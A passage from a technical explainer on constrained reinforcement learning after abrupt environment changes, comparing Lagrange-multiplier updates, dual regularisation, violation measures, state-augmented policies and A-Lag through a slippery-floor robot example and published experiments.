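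The version for an unknown budget restarts this algorithm with the queue at zero about every 2,150 episodes in a million-episode run. In the worked example, resetting λ to zero for an agent settled at λ = 15 would cause a net excess of 1,500, even if the floor had not changed. Scheduled resets can therefore cause the bursts they are meant to reduce.

### Dual regularisation

When some episodes may leave no safety margin, the required multiplier can be unbounded. Ding and Lavaei handle this with dual regularisation, which makes λ leak. In the notation used here, the update becomes

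λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d − ξλ))

where ξ sets the strength of the leak. If the lowest achievable cost is 5 units over the limit, λ levels off at 5/ξ instead of rising forever. With ξ = 0.1, that is 50. When the grip returns, λ has less far to fall.

The leak also leaves a permanent violation. Once λ stops moving, the excess cost equals ξλ. In the worked example with ξ = 0.1, λ settles at about 13.6 instead of 15, and cost stays about 1.4 units over the limit. Ding and Lavaei's theory makes ξ smaller for longer runs, which reduces this error but also weakens the protection against a very large λ. Their theory also requires knowing how much the constraint and the dynamics vary within each period between restarts. When every episode has a known safety margin, they set ξ to zero and cap λ instead.

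### How a bound can hide a burst

Both papers add up signed violations, so time below the limit offsets time above it. Suppose a robot spends 1,000 updates one unit below its limit and then has the worked example's burst, which exceeds the limit by 1,000 in total. Its cumulative violation is zero, although it hit every hazard in the burst. This measure is the net excess. Wei and colleagues use much the same identity in their proof, which bounds the total violation by the frame length times the final queue, plus estimation errors, minus a safety margin accumulated over the run.

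The proof of zero violation relies on that margin. The algorithm aims for a slightly stricter constraint in every episode, and over a long enough run the accumulated margin outweighs the violations. For a grid of 25 cells with four actions, ten-step episodes, a budget of 1 and a safety margin of one unit, the proof requires more than 10^50 episodes. This is a sufficient condition, so the algorithm may work much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee zero violation in any run of practical length.

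Wei and colleagues also ran a grid-world experiment with a limit of five collisions. Their method stayed within the limit, but an unconstrained algorithm and one designed for an unchanging environment exceeded it. They changed the transition probabilities in tiny equal steps that totaled 0.1 over the run, so the results provide little evidence about abrupt changes such as sudden ice.

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, use a stricter measure, gross violation. They count only the positive part of each episode's expected violation, because avoiding one collision does not undo an earlier crash. Over T episodes, their bound grows roughly as √T + C, where C measures how much the rewards and costs change.

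Stradi and colleagues rule out cancellation but keep the transition probabilities fixed, so their result does not cover a slippery floor. Their measure C also suits temporary disturbances better than lasting shifts, because it adds up, over all episodes, how far the current rewards and costs are from one fixed reference. If costs change for 100 episodes and then return to normal, C stays small. If they change permanently halfway through, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound then permits a violation in every episode. A variation budget would count the permanent change only once. Ding and Lavaei, like Wei and colleagues, cover lasting changes in dynamics but allow cancellation.

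### Late detection, false alarms and wrong estimates

A warm start helps less with each update that passes before the shift is detected. In the worked example, applying an exact start 20 updates late results in a gross violation of about 266 instead of 83. After 100 updates, 671 of the original 1,000 cost-unit updates of violation have already accumulated, so a perfect correction can prevent at most a third of the total.

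The engineer should set λ to its new value rather than add a fixed amount. After a delay of 20 updates, λ has already climbed from 5 to about 6.9. Adding the full 10 units would then raise it to about 16.9 and leave about 190 more units of allowance unused.

A detector that reacts faster will usually raise more false alarms. Suppose it raises one while the floor is still dry and λ = 5 is still correct. In the model, raising λ to 15 causes no violation, but cost falls more than 8 units below the limit and 1,000 units of allowance go unused. Resetting λ to zero causes a violation burst of 500, with cost peaking about 4 units over the limit.

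The value of acting on an alarm depends on how often alarms are right. In this example, acting on a correct alarm with an exact starting value prevents about 917 units of violation, and acting on a false one wastes 1,000 units of allowance. If a unit of violation is as bad as a unit of wasted allowance, acting is worthwhile when alarms are right a little over half the time. If a unit of violation is ten times as bad, one time in ten is enough. When the evidence is weak, the engineer could also move λ only part of the way towards its estimated value.

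Detecting a change is easier than identifying it. If ice is misclassified as a puddle from camera images, the system might load a multiplier of 3 when the correct value is 15. The net excess is then 1,200, which is worse than keeping the old value of 5. Comparing the first few batches with the expected recovery helps guard against such errors. In the model, starting at the correct λ reduces the excess from 10 to about 3.4 after ten updates, while keeping the old λ leaves it at about 9.6. An excess that hardly moves suggests that λ is still too low or that the policy is responding more slowly than expected. Measuring how much the policy changes per update helps distinguish between these two causes.

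Even a perfect estimate of the multiplier at the moment of the shift leaves some violations, because the robot still follows the policy it learned on the dry floor. An engineer who expects the same floors to return could store a policy with each multiplier and load both. The robot would then start with a policy suited to ice, but it would lose whatever it had learned since it last drove on ice.

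## Policies that respond to the multiplier without retraining

Even with a well-chosen warm start, policy lag remains. A policy that takes λ as an input can avoid this lag. If the robot has already learned to drive at λ = 0.5 and at λ = 0.9, it can switch between the two behaviors as soon as λ changes, even with frozen weights.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call this state augmentation, because λ becomes part of the state that the policy takes as input. During training, their algorithm samples many combinations of state and λ, and trains one network to maximise the weighted reward for each λ. Measured costs don't influence λ at this stage. During execution, the network's weights stay fixed. The agent starts at λ = 0, acts for a set number of steps, updates λ by the ordinary rule and passes the new value to the network.

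In the one-parameter model, this removes the policy's response time, so cost moves straight to its settled value for the current λ. Each update then multiplies the excess by 1 − GK_I, where G is the fall in settled cost per unit of λ. In the worked example, where cost jumps by 10 units and G is 1, the gross violation changes as follows.

| K_I | Ordinary policy | Policy with λ as an input |
|---|---|---|
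| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | about 136 | 100 |
| 1 | about 71 | 10 |

A policy that responds to the multiplier without retraining has no benefit when the multiplier is slow, since λ still has to accumulate the same net excess. When the multiplier is fast, the violation can end after a single batch. For the slippery robot, with G = 50 and K_I = 0.01, the excess would halve at every update and total 40, with no dip. By comparison, the ordinary policy had a gross violation of about 155 at the same gain.

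The gain K_I still has a limit. Cost overshoots if K_I is above 1/G, and the swings grow if it is above 2/G. If cost measurements arrive one update late, overshoot begins at 1/(4G), which is 0.005 for the robot. All of this assumes that the policy's response to λ, learned on the old floor, is still right on the new one.

### A task that no fixed weighting solves

Making λ an input also helps with a problem unrelated to speed. In the two-region task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should spend as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Tossing a coin at every step to choose between the two available moves solves the task, because the agent then spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

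A designer could replace the two requirements with fixed rewards. Each step at the base would earn 1, and each step in a region would earn that region's weight, λ₁ or λ₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step. The regions share the other half of its time, but they need two thirds.
- If either weight is above 1, the agent stays forever in the region with the larger weight and never visits the other.
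- If both weights are exactly 1, every place earns the same, so every policy is optimal, including the coin toss and all the wrong ones.

The weights of 1 are the correct multipliers in the usual mathematical sense, because the best penalised score they give, 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, equals the largest share of time the agent can spend at the base while meeting both requirements. Training could therefore find the correct multipliers and still not learn a correct policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread. A problem with fixed weights always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas constrained problems often require random choices.

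The agent switches between the regions as the multipliers rise and fall, so that it meets both requirements on average. Because the policy takes λ as an input, each switch happens without the long delay of the ordinary method.

Whether this counts as safe depends on the constraint. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) distinguishes limits on long-run averages, which permit temporary violations, from limits that must hold at every step. It applies state augmentation to average limits, with up to 1,000 simulated electricity users sharing one grid. Each user's policy takes λ as an input, and neighbours exchange their values of λ until they roughly agree. Brief spikes in demand may be acceptable on a grid. A robot that alternates between reckless and careful driving could meet an average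 limit of 25, but it would hit many hazards while driving recklessly.

### What the guarantee assumes

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the time averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward also comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the multiplier's step size and B bounds how far any step's reward can be from its requirement. Increasing η makes the multiplier respond faster but weakens the guarantee on reward.

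The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that each batch gives an unbiased estimate of the long-run averages. An appendix replaces the assumption of unbiased estimates with a weaker one. The proof also assumes that the policy is optimal for every λ it receives and that the transition probabilities stay the same.

A slippery floor breaks the last two assumptions together. For each λ, the network still produces the behaviour that was best on the dry floor, which may be a poor choice on ice. Part of the guarantee may still hold, because by the net-excess identity, average cost can't stay above the limit unless λ keeps rising. The robot can therefore still meet its limit in the long run if some available λ makes it careful enough, though it may earn less reward than a policy trained on ice would. But like the bounds for changing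 CMDPs, this long-run guarantee doesn't rule out a burst of violations.

### Adapting a mobile network after deployment

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) tests a policy of this kind under changing conditions. Its method, ATTUNE, manages a simulated mobile network with seven cells and normally 100 users. One program switches cells off to save energy, and another moves users between the cells that remain on. The constraint limits service degradation, which is the share of users who have no coverage or get less than 80% of the data rate they need. Only the energy-saving program receives λ, and neither program changes its weights after training.

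The designer of such a policy must choose which values of λ to train on. Ko and colleagues first drew λ from a fixed range of 0.4 to 15, but few of the resulting policies could reach the strictest and loosest service levels of interest. Widening the range to 0.1 to 50 improved coverage, but only 28% of the samples then led to useful service levels. Energy savings were 6.8 to 9.2 percentage points below those of policies trained separately for each level.

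For each training episode, ATTUNE instead draws a target degradation uniformly between 2.5% and 13%, looks up a multiplier for that target in a table, adds random variation and holds the result fixed for the episode. It then compares the measured degradation with the target and corrects the table. About two thirds of the samples fell in the useful range. All five trained policies covered the three service levels tested, with average savings within about 0.3 points of the specialised policies. The table also provides a warm start for each target.

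During operation, ATTUNE updates λ once per cycle, a compressed day of 3,600 one-second steps:

λ ← λ × exp(α(V − V*)/V*)

V is the measured degradation, V* is the target and α is 0.5. The rule keeps λ within a range based on the training table. It is integral control on the logarithm of λ, so the net excess depends on the ratio between the new and old multipliers. The rule raises λ faster than it lowers λ. Degradation can't go below zero, so one update can cut λ by at most 39%, but degradation at three times the target multiplies λ by 2.7.

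Ko and colleagues counted how many policy pairs kept average degradation within half a percentage point of the target.

| Condition | λ updated from measurements | λ fixed at its table value |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions, three targets | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Load-balancing program from another training run | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

All six misses under changed load were on the safe side, with less degradation than the target allowed. Replacing the load-balancing program is close to a dynamics shift, because it changes what happens to users when the energy-saving program switches off a cell, while the service limit stays the same.

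Much of the benefit comes from the feedback rather than from using λ as the input. Ko and colleagues also trained a policy that takes the service target itself as an input. When they used measurements to correct that input, the policy tracked the target in 14 of 15 cases under training conditions and in all 20 cases with a different partner. It saved about half a percentage point less energy than ATTUNE at equal degradation.

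### Multiplier lag without policy lag

In another experiment, Ko and colleagues changed the conditions every 40 cycles without resetting λ. They tightened and then restored the target, reduced and then restored the load, and then replaced the partner program. The weights were frozen, so the policy could not lag behind λ. These runs therefore seem to be the most direct published measurement of multiplier lag in a deep agent after an abrupt change.

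The median agent took 11 cycles to get back on target after the change of partner, and 18 or 19 after the load changed or the target was restored. These times include a ten-cycle measuring window, so agents recovered from the partner change almost immediately. In the slower cases, the logarithm of λ had to change by about 2. For λ to rise that far with a target of 5%, degradation must exceed the target by a net total of 2 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.2, equivalent to four cycles at twice the target. When Ko and colleagues changed conditions every 20 cycles instead, only two of five agents were on target by the end of the period after the load fell, and the same number by the end of the period after the target was restored.

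A larger α would shorten the lag but make λ noisier. The analysis predicts that response time is proportional to 1/α and the random variation in log λ is proportional to √α. In a test on a policy trained with the fixed range, an eightfold increase in α made λ vary about 3.5 times as much. The √α scaling alone predicts a factor of 2.8, and the full formula predicts 3.2.

Feedback can't help once λ reaches the end of its range. With 125 users, average degradation was 10.7% against a target of 5%, and with 150 it was 27.6%. Even keeping every cell on would have missed the target at these loads. A simple rule that stopped switching cells off during heavy traffic did slightly better, at 9.2% and 24.3%.

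λ can also reach the top of its range when the target is achievable. Ko and colleagues paired energy-saving programs trained with 75 users with partners trained with 100, and ran them with 100 users. Only 12 of 20 pairs tracked the target, and two of the five energy-saving programs reached the upper bound on λ. Similarly, a robot trained only on dry floors could reach the largest λ it was trained on when driving on ice and still drive too fast.

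### Reweighting a fixed policy's actions

State augmentation requires training across many values of λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* introduces a method called A-Lag that avoids this. Its base policy is a transformer that imitates recorded behaviour from a teacher and adapts to a new task through a growing record of its own episodes, without changing its weights. A separate output predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. A-Lag then changes the probability of each action a:

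new probability ∝ old probability × exp(−λĉ(a))

Suppose the robot is equally likely to go straight, with a predicted cost of 1, or turn, with a predicted cost of 0. Its chance of going straight falls from 50% to 27% at λ = 1 and to about 5% at λ = 3.

For a fixed history, raising λ lowers the expected predicted cost at a rate equal to the variance of the predicted cost across actions. Raising λ therefore changes the robot's behaviour only if the actions differ in predicted cost. If the robot is already sliding and every action has the same predicted cost, raising λ scales every action's weight by the same factor, so the action probabilities stay the same.

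A-Lag also penalises only the cost of the next step. It therefore doesn't penalise accelerating towards a hazard two metres away, which incurs no cost on that step but may make a collision unavoidable. A state-augmented policy can learn to slow down earlier because its training also accounts for future costs.

A-Lag starts each deployment at λ = 0, so the first episode has no correction. After every episode, it updates λ in proportion to how far the episode's cost was over or under its budget. In the small grid world DarkRoom, the budget goes up to 15 and λ is capped at 1, so an episode that exceeds its budget by 6 raises λ by 6/15 = 0.4.

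The experiments covered five environments: DarkRoom, two navigation tasks with hidden hazards (PointGoal and CarGoal), and two running robots with a hidden speed limit (HalfCheetah and Ant). Each used three training seeds. Violation rate and mean excess both fell after the first episode in all five environments. The multiplier can't explain the whole drop, because in HalfCheetah and Ant the plain imitation policy's constraint cost also fell sharply at that point, simply from having one episode in its record.

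### Frequency and size of violations

Running the same network with λ held at zero isolates the multiplier's effect. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the result at λ = 0, then with λ adapting. The middle column is mean excess divided by violation rate.

| Environment | Violation rate | Excess per violating episode | Mean excess | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.209 → 0.180 | 2.6 → 2.2 | 0.54 → 0.39 | 0.877 → 0.832 |
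| PointGoal | 0.139 → 0.137 | 30.5 → 28.3 | 4.24 → 3.88 | 0.156 → 0.164 |
| CarGoal | 0.201 → 0.164 | 28.5 → 24.3 | 5.72 → 3.99 | 0.506 → 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.182 → 0.158 | 12.1 → 12.6 | 2.20 → 1.99 | 220.9 → 218.5 |
| Ant | 0.210 → 0.184 | 7.4 → 12.1 | 1.56 → 2.23 | 289.0 → 286.4 |

Mean excess counts episodes within budget as zero, so it equals the violation rate times the average excess of the episodes that violate. In Ant, the multiplier made violations about 12% rarer but 63% larger, so the mean excess rose by 43%. Someone who saw only the violation rate would conclude that the multiplier made Ant safer.

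The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag broke its budget in 15.8% of episodes, compared with 12.3% for the separately trained imitation policy. But it overspent by about 13 units each time instead of 20, so its mean excess was lower. Frequency is the better guide to safety if any breach causes serious harm, such as shutting down a factory line, while mean excess is better if damage grows with each extra unit of cost.

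It is unclear why violations grew in Ant. Most of the rise in average cost came from one of the three seeds, so the rise may not be typical. In Ant, a fixed λ of 10 had a lower violation rate than the adaptive multiplier (0.174) and a lower mean excess (1.78). In the other four environments, the adaptive multiplier had a lower mean excess than a fixed multiplier chosen on training tasks.

The multiplier reduced final return by about 5% in DarkRoom, 9% in CarGoal and 1% for each running robot. A-Lag's return in Ant was 18% lower than that of the separately trained imitation policy, but almost all of that gap was present at λ = 0. A-Lag's advantage over the imitation policy also depended on the training data. Across varying mixes of strong and weak teachers, A-Lag had the lower average cost in 16 of 25 comparisons.

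### If the physics changed mid-deployment

A-Lag's tests moved goals and hazards or changed the hidden speed limit, but they never changed the physics, and each deployment kept one task throughout. If the floor turned slippery halfway through a deployment, λ would start from its current value, which could be zero after a run of safe episodes. The first slippery episode would then go uncorrected, like the first episode of a new deployment.

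Later corrections would rely on cost predictions learned from the teacher's actions on dry floors. If the network predicts that braking late is harmless, a larger λ does not make late braking less likely. Costs then stay high and λ climbs to its cap. On a plot, this would look like a multiplier that responds too slowly. The record of recent episodes might help the network revise its predictions, but the experiments did not test this.

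Training on many combinations of friction and λ could prepare either kind of policy for ice, if the robot can sense the friction or infer it from recent experience. Such training is easiest in a simulator. A real robot that kept learning after the shift would collect experience mainly at its current λ, so its behaviour at other values would remain out of date. Practising at low values of λ would update its behaviour there, but would require driving recklessly on ice.
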